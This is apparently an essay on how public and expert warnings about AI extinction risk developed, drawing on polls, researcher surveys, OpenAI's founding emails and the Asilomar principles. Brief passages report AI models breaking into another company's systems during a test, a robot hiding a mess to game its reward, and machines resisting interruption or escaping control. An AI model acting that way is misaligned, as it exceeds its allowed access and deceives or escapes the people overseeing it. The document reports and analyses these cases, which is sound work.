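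YouGov's British polling series offers a rough test of how warnings affected the public before there was an AI product that everyone could use. Between 2016 and early 2022, Musk spoke to the governors, Hawking spoke in Lisbon and Russell published his book, but the number of people who named AI as a likely cause of extinction did not suddenly increase. This suggests that the later warnings of the 2010s had little lasting effect on the British public. However, the series started after the most famous warnings, so it cannot measure their effect. Respondents also had only three choices, and from 2020 on some may have given one to Covid that they would otherwise have given to AI.

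Events with no direct connection to AI, and not only warnings from famous scientists, can change how journalists write about it. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* analysed 7,840 articles from liberal and conservative American outlets. The liberal outlets were more averse to AI, largely because they were more concerned that it would magnify social biases. Coverage became more negative after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020, though the pandemic may also have affected it. These findings are evidence about journalists, not their readers.

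Experiments can isolate the effect of a warning because the researcher decides who reads it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines show that warnings can change people's opinions, at least for the few minutes between reading a headline and answering a question. A real warning might have a larger effect, since it comes from a famous person and friends discuss it for days, or a smaller one, since most people never read it and others soon forget it. In message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, extinction did worse than everyday subjects, which is some reason to doubt that Hawking and Musk chose the most effective message.

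To measure the effect of a real warning, a pollster would have to ask a large sample the same question shortly before and shortly after it, in a month without an important new product. YouGov surveyed Americans in December 2014, shortly after Hawking's warning, but without answers to the same question from November, there is no way to tell how many of the worried young people were already worried before he spoke.

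## Whether the warners spoke for those who knew the field

Hawking was an expert on black holes, and Musk ran companies that made cars and rockets. Neither was an AI researcher, yet by 2015 newspapers treated both as authorities on what AI might do to humanity. In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology then at the University of Edinburgh, called such figures "expanding experts", meaning people who are eminent in one field and speak with authority on another.

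Galanos followed the warners' statements in the press from 2014 to 2018 and argued that these had together made AI look like a threat to human existence and influenced government papers in Europe and the United States. Galanos also argued that AI experts were mostly missing from the debate. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos said that Hawking and Musk had popularised doomsday scenarios with "little to no AI programming knowledge".

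### Were the specialists absent?

Stuart Russell does not fit this account. He knew the field as well as anyone, co-wrote the 2014 article with Hawking, and was still making the argument in 2019. Most of the first signers of the January 2015 open letter were AI researchers too. The idea also came from people who understood computers. In a 2016 MIT Technology Review article, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe listed Turing, Wiener, Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among those who had pointed to the risk.

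Galanos is closer to the truth about the press coverage. Reporters gave most of their attention to Hawking and Musk, even in stories about the article and the letter. Specialists took part in the debate, but newspaper readers would hardly have known that, or what most specialists thought.

It is less clear that the outsiders' ignorance made them wrong. Musk took his argument from Bostrom, who had built on Good, so anyone who distrusts Musk can read them instead. His lack of training matters more where he made his own claims, as when he told the governors in 2017 that he had seen the most advanced AI and that they should be worried.

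### What 25 insiders told Galanos

Galanos then interviewed 25 British specialists between 2017 and 2019. Most worked at or near one AI and robotics centre run jointly by two universities in the same city. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, gives them joking pseudonyms such as Edmond Intelligendson. The questions were mainly about what AI is, what people promise it will do and who funds it, so the interviews are better evidence of the specialists' views on AI publicity in general than of their views on extinction.

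Many of the specialists disliked the publicity because it led people to expect, or fear, more than the specialists could deliver. "Dalia Virtualia", who worked on robots and virtual environments, wanted to build a useful domestic helper and said even this was not on the horizon. She could do without "visions of robots taking over the world". "Intelligendson" thought the public was so receptive because science fiction has no limits, so when people see one piece of it become real, they start to think the rest might too.

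But the insiders exaggerated as well, and many admitted it. Virtualia described a psychologist who wanted to use a small desktop robot to help children with autism. His colleagues told him not to promise that it would understand the children's speech, because speech recognition did not yet work on children's voices. The reviewers then refused to approve the proposal unless he promised that it would. "Aaron Auticous", who had worked in AI since the 1980s, defended the field's famous failed predictions as "motivational statements", made to attract others to the work. He worried that politicians would mistake them for forecasts.

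This weakens the contrast between sober specialists and excitable celebrities. A researcher who needs grants has reason to promise too much and to resent anyone who frightens funders. Galanos also found that the specialists complained about having little say in AI policy but showed little desire to help make it. Their absence was therefore partly their own choice.

Some of what they said was close to the warnings. Intelligendson complained that engineers used to adjust neural networks carefully, but with deep learning they just added layers and data until the network worked. Nobody knew what the resulting systems had learned, and he doubted whether anyone was justified in using them on real problems. Wiener had worried about much the same thing in 1960.

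Galanos acknowledges that the sample included almost no one from industry and that the centre's outlook differed greatly from Silicon Valley's. Researchers at DeepMind, who had joined a company that aimed to build human-level AI, might have given very different answers.

### The first surveys

A survey can reach far more people than Galanos could interview. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a preprint (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), reports the 2012–2013 survey that Bostrom relied on in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked when there would be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was between 2040 and 2050. Respondents expected superintelligence within another 30 years, and put the chance that it would turn out "bad" or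 "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three.

Müller and Bostrom sent the questions to 549 people, and 170 (31%) replied. Two of their four groups were people who had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on general-purpose AI, and who presumably found the subject more important than most researchers did. The third was the Greek association for AI. The fourth was the 100 most cited authors in the field, only 29 of whom answered. On average, those 29 gave existential catastrophe an 8% chance, compared with 24% among those who had attended conferences on general-purpose AI. The "one in three" therefore depends a good deal on whom Müller and Bostrom asked.

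Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought the sample was poor and ran his own poll in 2016. He wrote to 193 fellows of the AAAI, the society's most distinguished members, and 80 answered (41%). He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when it would arrive. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni concluded that for 92.5% of these experts superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon, and the headline of his article was that experts did not think it was a threat to humanity.

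Dafoe and Russell replied that the two surveys agreed. A researcher who expected human-level AI around 2050 and superintelligence up to 30 years later would appear to take the subject seriously in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The same researcher would have to choose "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and would be counted as seeing no threat. Russell, himself a fellow, had chosen that answer.

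The disagreement was over whether experts who thought superintelligence was distant could still consider it dangerous. Etzioni assumed that experts did not believe in a danger they placed more than 25 years away. Dafoe and Russell thought that by this logic people should also ignore the worst effects of climate change. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked no questions about danger, whereas more than half of the highly cited researchers in the earlier survey had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or more.

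Dafoe and Russell were right that a question about dates cannot show whether people are afraid. Etzioni's question was also too coarse to show much about when people expected superintelligence. Someone who expected it in 2045 had to choose the same answer as someone who expected it in 2500, and so did someone who thought there was a 30% chance of it within 25 years. But Dafoe and Russell's own evidence was thin, since "more than half" of 29 people may be as few as 15. They also joked that Etzioni could have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. That claim would be too strong, because he had given people no way to say that they didn't know. The most awkward result for Bostrom is that a quarter of the respondents, twenty distinguished researchers, answered that the superintelligence he warned about would never happen.

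Etzioni did not defend his inference in the reply the magazine printed below theirs. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

### Asking everyone who published

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, avoided picking experts by hand. In 2016 she and her colleagues wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had presented papers at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21%) replied. Grace's team asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom's. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad result, such as human extinction, at 5%.

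Grace's team also showed some respondents a passage by Russell explaining why a machine with the wrong objective could be dangerous. About 70% thought it described at least a moderately important problem, but only 5% placed it among the most important problems in the field. 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. These answers are probably the best single piece of evidence about the warnings of the 2010s. Most researchers accepted that Russell had described a real problem but, like Ng and Littman, thought it could wait.

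AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that the 2016 paper was the 16th most discussed in the world the following year. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the group repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions. This makes it the only long series of its kind. The table lists the main surveys.

| Year of the answers | Who replied | Response rate | Even chance of human-level AI, as each survey defined it | Danger |
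|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | 31% | 2040 to 2050 | One in three for a bad or extremely bad result |
| 2016 | 80 AAAI fellows | 41% | No question | No question |
| 2016 | 352 conference authors | 21% | 2061 | Median of 5% for an extremely bad result |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors | 15% | 2047 | Median of 5% for extinction or similar |
| December 2024 | 2,052 authors | 10% | 2042 | Median of 10% for extinction or similar |

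The 2023 results appeared in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of the respondents answered a question about the chance of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the average to 16.2%. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines said researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. They left out disempowerment, which would include a future where people survive but machines make every important decision.

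About 68% of these researchers thought that good results from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad result, and more than half of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. A typical AI researcher was uncertain in both directions, so neither the "doomers" nor the people who called them hysterical could fairly say that he agreed with them.

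AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the details. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023, and kept 1,580 respondents after removing those it had invited by mistake. The median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment doubled to 10%. When the team combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

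The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 1%, 5% and 10%, so the median can double when a fairly small group changes its mind.

### How far to trust the answers

The response rate is the most obvious weakness. In the latest round, about 760 people, just under 4% of those invited, gave the danger at least a 10% chance. AI Impacts would have mistaken a small minority for half the field if everyone who ignored the invitation thought the danger negligible. That is very unlikely, since people ignore surveys mostly because they are busy. But worried researchers may have been somewhat keener to reply, and the survey itself cannot show by how much.

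Interest in the subject can greatly affect survey results. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience nearly the same question, and the average answer was 50.5%. The researchers' much lower figures suggest that Grace's method at least avoids the worst of this bias.

Small changes in wording also move the answers by decades. In the latest round, respondents gave an even chance of machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every *occupation*, the date was 2098. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two answers should be close, and the survey team cannot fully explain the gap. Answers that differ by 56 years depending on the wording do not reflect settled beliefs, and the same may be true of the percentages given for extinction.

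When researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to describe their concerns in their own words, only 3% named existential risk as the main one. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) argues that the AI Impacts surveys steer people towards extreme outcomes by listing them. That is possible, but the results are compatible, because a researcher who thinks there is a small chance of catastrophe may still name something else as the main concern. When AI Impacts asked about particular scenarios, 83% of researchers said that false information such as deepfakes warranted substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

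It isn't obvious that AI researchers are the right people to ask, either. Knowing how to build the systems is different from knowing how to forecast them or what a superintelligence would do. Intelligibberish cites another survey in which only 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the main reason Bostrom gave for expecting trouble. It adds that the least worried experts are those who know least about safety theory. This may be because the arguments persuade those who study them, or because only people who were already worried study them.

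The field was split almost evenly on policy. AI Impacts asked respondents which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In December 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Respondents agreed much more about research, and 72% wanted more work on AI safety, which Russell and the 2015 letter had asked for.

Opinion may have shifted since then. From 1 to 9 October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published on AI, and almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible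 that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, although 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The poll is only weak evidence, because the respondents were volunteers who answered online, and even a perfectly random sample of this size could be wrong by about ten percentage points.

Some surveys define "catastrophe" to include much milder events than the warnings described. In a study that MIT researchers published in June 2026, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But losses of more than $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause, were enough to qualify, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

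Experts are also more optimistic about AI than the public. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. So the warnings of the 2010s went further than the typical researcher would have, especially about urgency. But they did not contradict the field, because in every survey on the question, a large share of researchers have said the danger is real.

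### When the builders began to warn

Geoffrey Hinton was uneasy about AI long before he warned about it publicly. The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom describes a conversation between the two at a London conference in 2015. Hinton said that he did not expect the kind of AI Bostrom feared before 2070, but that political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research, Hinton replied that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

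In 2023, after leaving Google, Hinton signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. People who ran the leading laboratories also signed it. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind among the signatories. By September 2026 Hinton was telling the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, though he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

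The Future of Life Institute published a more demanding statement in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported building it. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, along with Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had earlier said that AI might kill everyone, did not sign.

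For most of the next year the pessimists seemed to be losing the argument, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned. NDTV reports that he claimed the people building AI sincerely think it might kill everyone by the end of the decade.

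Several specialists backed him. The head of one of Anthropic's safety teams publicly put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method companies use to train chatbots on human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

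On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate their pace, and governments to cooperate. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, joined the warners on 22 November. An Anthropic employee had just claimed that the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Nobody had yet checked the proof. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI that was free to improve itself without limits, or of one a thousand times more capable than they were in every field.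 He also accused his industry of "lazy thinking" for treating superintelligence as inevitable.

The two main schools of AI had long been rivals. Researchers who wrote explicit rules and symbols remembered the AI winters and tended to reject talk of existential risk, while those who worked on neural networks had often avoided the name "AI". Galanos thinks that Hinton, besides having a change of heart, helped make "neural networks" and "AI" mean the same thing by returning to the name, and so helped decide whose fears would count as expert. Galanos may be right, but the companies are building neural networks. If the danger comes from them, it is reasonable to listen to people who know how they work.

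### The question of motive

In 2014 critics could say that the warners did not understand AI, but by 2023 they were more likely to say that the warners were selling it. Warning that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful, which a company may want investors to believe. Critics also accused the companies of using distant dangers to distract governments from present ones. Others, including Ng and LeCun in 2023, thought that large companies wanted strict rules because small rivals and makers of free software could not afford to follow them.

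The second and third of these charges, that companies want less regulation and that they want more, could both be true of different rules. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI systems. A month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI law, which covered products the company was already selling. In 2024 OpenAI opposed the California bill on catastrophic risks that the governor later vetoed. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI preferred future rules to present ones, though a company may have honest objections to a particular bill.

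It is difficult to make the same case against the warners of 2014. Hawking had no AI to sell. Musk was giving money away and did not help found OpenAI until the end of 2015. Altman wrote in February 2015, several months before he had a laboratory to promote, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Both men gave this fear as a reason for starting OpenAI. Musk also supported the California bill in 2024, which would have applied to his own AI company.

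Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes a subtler motive. The historian David Brock calls such fears "wishful worries", meaning problems that would be nicer to have than the painful ones people do have. An engineer may enjoy believing that his work could decide the fate of the species. This could explain why an idea appeals to engineers, but, as with Ceglowski's remarks about religion, the idea may still be true. *AI Risks* also notes that many of those giving warnings were developing AI as fast as they could.

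Zuckerberg wrote in an August 2026 essay that he could not understand why anyone who believed AI would take most jobs, and much of humanity's relevance, "would rush to build that future". The builders' usual answer is that if they stopped, somebody less careful would get there first. Coxon said his former colleagues at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race". People can sincerely believe this, and Vinge predicted the situation in 1993. But the belief is also convenient for anyone who owns shares in an AI company, because they can warn about AI and still profit from it.

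One way to judge people's motives for giving a warning is by what they give up to do it. Hinton gave up his job at Google, and Coxon gave up his at Anthropic, reportedly before his shares had vested. Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he also said executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. This is one man's account of private conversations, but if he is right, the companies' public statements understate their leaders' fears, which is the opposite of what one would expect from an advertisement.

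Other warners gave up very little by speaking out. Signing the 2023 statement did not commit anyone to a particular action. When the commentator Jon Favreau responded to Wang's post by calling on politicians to stop the laboratories, Wang wrote that he was proud of Meta's work on safety and that the company was investing more in it every day. He added that Zuckerberg wanted all laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than to let AI improve itself. Meta has billions of customers, so it might find that rule easier to follow than its rivals would. Wang may have been sincere, but the post was also good publicity for his employer.

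Amodei's essay falls somewhere in between. Inviting in outside evaluators is a real risk for Anthropic, because they might find embarrassing things. An agreement to slow down together would hurt Anthropic less, because it would also hold back its competitors.

### Whether the builders settle the matter

Warnings from the people building AI mostly answer the objection that only people who don't understand AI are afraid of it. But AI executives do not speak for the whole field any more than Hawking did. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts the average expert with Amodei, who had predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything. Executives see unreleased models that other researchers don't, which is a reason to take them more seriously, but their need to raise billions of dollars is a reason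 for skepticism.

The objection from motive has become stronger for the same reason, since nearly everyone with inside knowledge of the best systems now has money or a career at stake. It is weakest against people who have left, like Coxon, and against the surveys, because a researcher who fills in an anonymous form isn't advertising anything. AI Impacts believes that its sample contains too few people from the leading companies, because those companies publish less than they used to, but that is almost an advantage here. Any bias among the respondents may well be towards playing the danger down, because most of them depend on public goodwill towards AI. Half of them still put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10% or more.

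Nobody outside the companies can easily check what the builders say they have seen. The governors couldn't easily check what Musk said he had seen in 2017, either. Amodei and Altman have promised to admit evaluators. These evaluators could help if they understand the systems, own no shares in the companies, and are free to publish what they find.

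## What the warnings changed in research, companies and government

Musk's $10 million for research is the easiest effect of the warnings to trace. He attended the Future of Life Institute's meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and CSER (2015) reported on the 15th that he had made the gift and that most of it would pay for technical work. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes him as explaining that leading AI researchers were saying safety was important and that he agreed with them. By his own account, then, the researchers' open letter helped prompt the gift. But he had been recommending Bostrom's book since the previous August, so he might well have paid for similar work without the meeting and the letter, which gave him a group of respected researchers to support.

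### What the money paid for

The Future of Life Institute invited applications for a first round of about $6 million in grants, received nearly 300 and chose 37 projects. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, added $1,186,000 because the institute would otherwise have had to reject some good proposals. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the round as the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety.

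Russell led one of several projects on how machines could learn what people value. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on aligning superintelligent systems with human values, and other teams studied how AI systems could explain their decisions or how AI might affect the economy. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports grants of $136,000 for a study of how to keep weapons under "meaningful human control" and $1.5 million for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge. Of the projects highlighted in the grant announcement, only MIRI's was described as concerning superintelligence. In this case, fear of superintelligence led to funding for work on some nearer problems, though critics complained that it took money from such problems.

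Most of the grants were small. Excluding the Oxford and Cambridge centre, they averaged about $160,000 for up to three years, roughly enough for one graduate student. The institute had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small sums drove away some strong applicants from leading institutions, and that this was partly why the winning projects included rather little deep learning, the technique behind the systems that people worry about now.

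Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of this research would have been funded without Musk, but doubted that most of it would. It knew many of the applicants. One of its analysts had run MIRI, another had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and two more shared a house with MIRI's new director. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, but they are a reason not to rely too heavily on its praise for the proposals.

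Other grants followed Musk's gift. The Leverhulme Trust gave £10 million in December 2015 for a Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to start Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million, three times what Musk had given. Early in 2019 it gave $55 million to start a Georgetown University centre on technology and national security, though much of its work has little to do with superintelligence.

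It is hard to say how much of this growth the public warnings caused. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in March 2015, soon after the best-known warnings, but its staff could have heard the argument from colleagues who had worked for Bostrom rather than from the press. Bostrom's reasoning probably did more to raise this money than Hawking's fame. Publicity may have mattered more for Musk, who wanted respected researchers to support the cause before he funded it.

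Researchers also found a way to work on safety without first agreeing about superintelligence. In June 2016 a group from Google, OpenAI and two universities published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which described ways ordinary machines might go wrong. One example was a cleaning robot that covers up a mess because its builders reward it for not seeing any. Researchers can study this behavior in small programs today, and a much more capable machine might do the same.

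MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) collects replies to an American government request for information, which show how widely the idea of safety research appealed. Bostrom's institute recommended research on how to interrupt a machine that has an incentive to resist, and had already begun such work with DeepMind. The AAAI wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and complained about commentary by prominent people from other fields. Yet it also asked the government to fund a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". Safety research could evidently gain supporters who rejected the warnings, so its growth is poor evidence that the warnings had persuaded people.

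### How OpenAI began

On 11 December 2015 Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, became co-chairs of OpenAI, a new non-profit laboratory. In its launch statement, the laboratory promised to develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to make money for shareholders (OpenAI, 2015). The founders wrote that it was hard to imagine how much good human-level AI might do, and equally hard to imagine the damage "if built or used incorrectly." They did not mention superintelligence or extinction in the statement.

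The founders wrote much more frankly in their private emails, which became public through a lawsuit Musk later brought. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of these emails, starts with a message Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and believed the answer was "almost definitely not." If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", referring to the American programme that built the atomic bomb.

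A month later Altman proposed that the laboratory should create the first general AI and treat safety as "a first-class requirement." A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant when it was unclear, and he suggested himself, Musk, Gates and two other technology billionaires. Musk replied that he agreed with everything.

*All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field, 2026) describes an email from that November in which Musk offered the project his time, even if doing so somewhat hurt Tesla and SpaceX. He wrote that "action should follow belief" if he really believed that AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat.

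These emails are the strongest evidence that fear of superintelligence had any specific effect, because two founders discussed the danger in private before they had a laboratory to promote. The evidence is imperfect because Altman wanted Musk's money and knew what Musk was afraid of, and Musk later accused him in court of exploiting that fear. Musk was also afraid of DeepMind in particular. In February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if it won. He may have both feared superintelligence and hated the thought of a rival building it, and the emails do not show which feeling was stronger.

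The launch statement said that donors had committed $1 billion. Musk had chosen the figure because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He had also promised to cover whatever the other donors did not give. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his contribution in the first years at $38 million, less than 4% of the $1 billion.

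OpenAI also said that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. About three weeks after the launch, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers wrote to Musk that this openness might make the world less safe, and referred him to an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the essay's argument for his colleagues: if AI improves very suddenly, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing all the research would let an unscrupulous person with enough computers build unsafe AI first.

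Sutskever did not dispute this. He answered that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing their work was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". The public had received a hint of this limit in the launch statement. The copy that Conn (2015) published on the day of the launch, in *OpenAI Announced*, says AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

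### Did the warnings help start a race?

Musk and Altman feared what might happen if companies raced to build superintelligence, and they responded by founding OpenAI, which became another competitor. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone in the new group a huge counter-offer, and he asked to raise their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 the next day. Two months later, Musk told his colleagues to pay even more, warning that they would "get whipped by Deepmind" if they did not hire the best people in the world.

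In a comment on the collected emails, one reader argues that OpenAI greatly intensified a contest in which DeepMind had had no real competitor, and that OpenAI could not have started without Musk. Another compares the founders' reasoning to temptation in the New Testament, arguing that even someone who is sure harm will come should not be the person who hastens it. Musk himself had seen that OpenAI might do harm. When he asked the head of the chip maker Nvidia for an early supercomputer in April 2016, he described OpenAI's goal as safe AI and added "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

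Altman had already replied to this objection in his first email, where he said that AI would come anyway. Google had bought DeepMind early in 2014, before Hawking's article or Bostrom's book, so the warnings cannot have started the competition. Companies were also paying enormous salaries before OpenAI joined in. According to the emails, Facebook was paying one researcher $800,000 a year, much of it in shares. In 2017, Google's researchers invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and its rivals.

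This is good evidence that someone would have built powerful AI, but weaker evidence that they would have done it as soon. By 2021 Google had a capable chatbot but kept it from the public. It rushed out a competing product within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. OpenAI therefore probably brought the commercial race forward by at least a year or so, though there is no way to test this.

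If safety researchers mainly need time to think, the lost year matters, because OpenAI took some of that time away. But people who doubted the value of early research believed that researchers mainly need capable machines to study, and OpenAI may have supplied those sooner.

Any competitor can also justify its work by saying "It will come anyway," and each new competitor makes that more true for the rest. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and Musk founded xAI in 2023, both citing safety as one of their reasons. Each may have been right that they would be more careful than the others, but four companies that believe this will probably develop AI faster than one would.

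Even so, the objection is much more about what Musk did with his fear than about his expressing it in public. He could have founded OpenAI without talking about demons at MIT, or done the reverse. The people he and Altman had to persuade were researchers, donors and each other. Publicity helped in smaller ways. Musk asked his colleagues to write the launch statement partly for the general public, because he thought it would be valuable to have the public want OpenAI to succeed.

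### Twenty-three principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second meeting, at Asilomar, where the AAAI's panel had met in 2009. This time it wanted the participants to agree on a set of principles. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how it drafted them. The staff collected opinions from existing reports on AI, reduced them to a list of principles, sent the list to the participants before the meeting, and revised it heavily in response. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles and wrote new ones, or in some cases competing versions of the same one. Everyone then voted on every version.

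The institute kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported. Just over a tenth of participants could therefore block any principle, so drafters who wanted to keep one had a strong reason to word it vaguely. Gizmodo reported that the discussions were often contentious.

The last five of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) deal with the long term. Under these principles, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI capabilities. They should plan carefully for advanced AI, because it could profoundly change the history of life on Earth. They should work to reduce catastrophic and existential risks with efforts "commensurate with their expected impact", and keep strict control over systems that improve or copy themselves. Superintelligence "should only be developed in the service of widely shared ethical ideals",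 for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organisation.

The principle about existential risk shows the effect of the 90% rule. The effort it requires depends on the expected impact, so someone who thinks the impact is zero can sign it and do nothing, while others who think the impact is enormous can read it as a demand for a huge effort.

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles but was uneasy about the one on upper limits. He agreed that scientists should not make unjustified assumptions, but he thought the principle implied that superhuman AI might arrive very soon, which would distract people from larger and nearer problems. He was much more worried about lost jobs, and about a terrorist programming an AI to kill people, than about an AI deciding to kill on its own. Roman Yampolskiy, who wrote the surveys of objections to AI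 risk, supported the same principle with reasoning common in cryptography, where computer scientists plan for the worst case so that they are still safe if they turn out to be wrong.

The principles were still a change from the open letter of January 2015, which had not used the word "superintelligence". Two years later, at least nine in ten of the participants endorsed a principle about how people should develop it. The institute lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers among the signatories, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Sutskever of OpenAI, whose laboratories were by then competing to hire the same people. By signing, both agreed that teams should cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards".

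This is fair evidence that superintelligence had become a respectable subject in AI research, but weaker evidence that AI researchers in general had changed their minds. The institute chose whom to invite, and people who found the subject silly had little reason to come. The principles also include no way to enforce them.

### What official papers said about superintelligence

Governments began to publish reports on AI in 2016. In May the White House announced a series of workshops, one of them on safety and control, and in October it released the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The report described an intelligence explosion that might leave people "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst", and noted that influential industry leaders had recently drawn attention to such fears.

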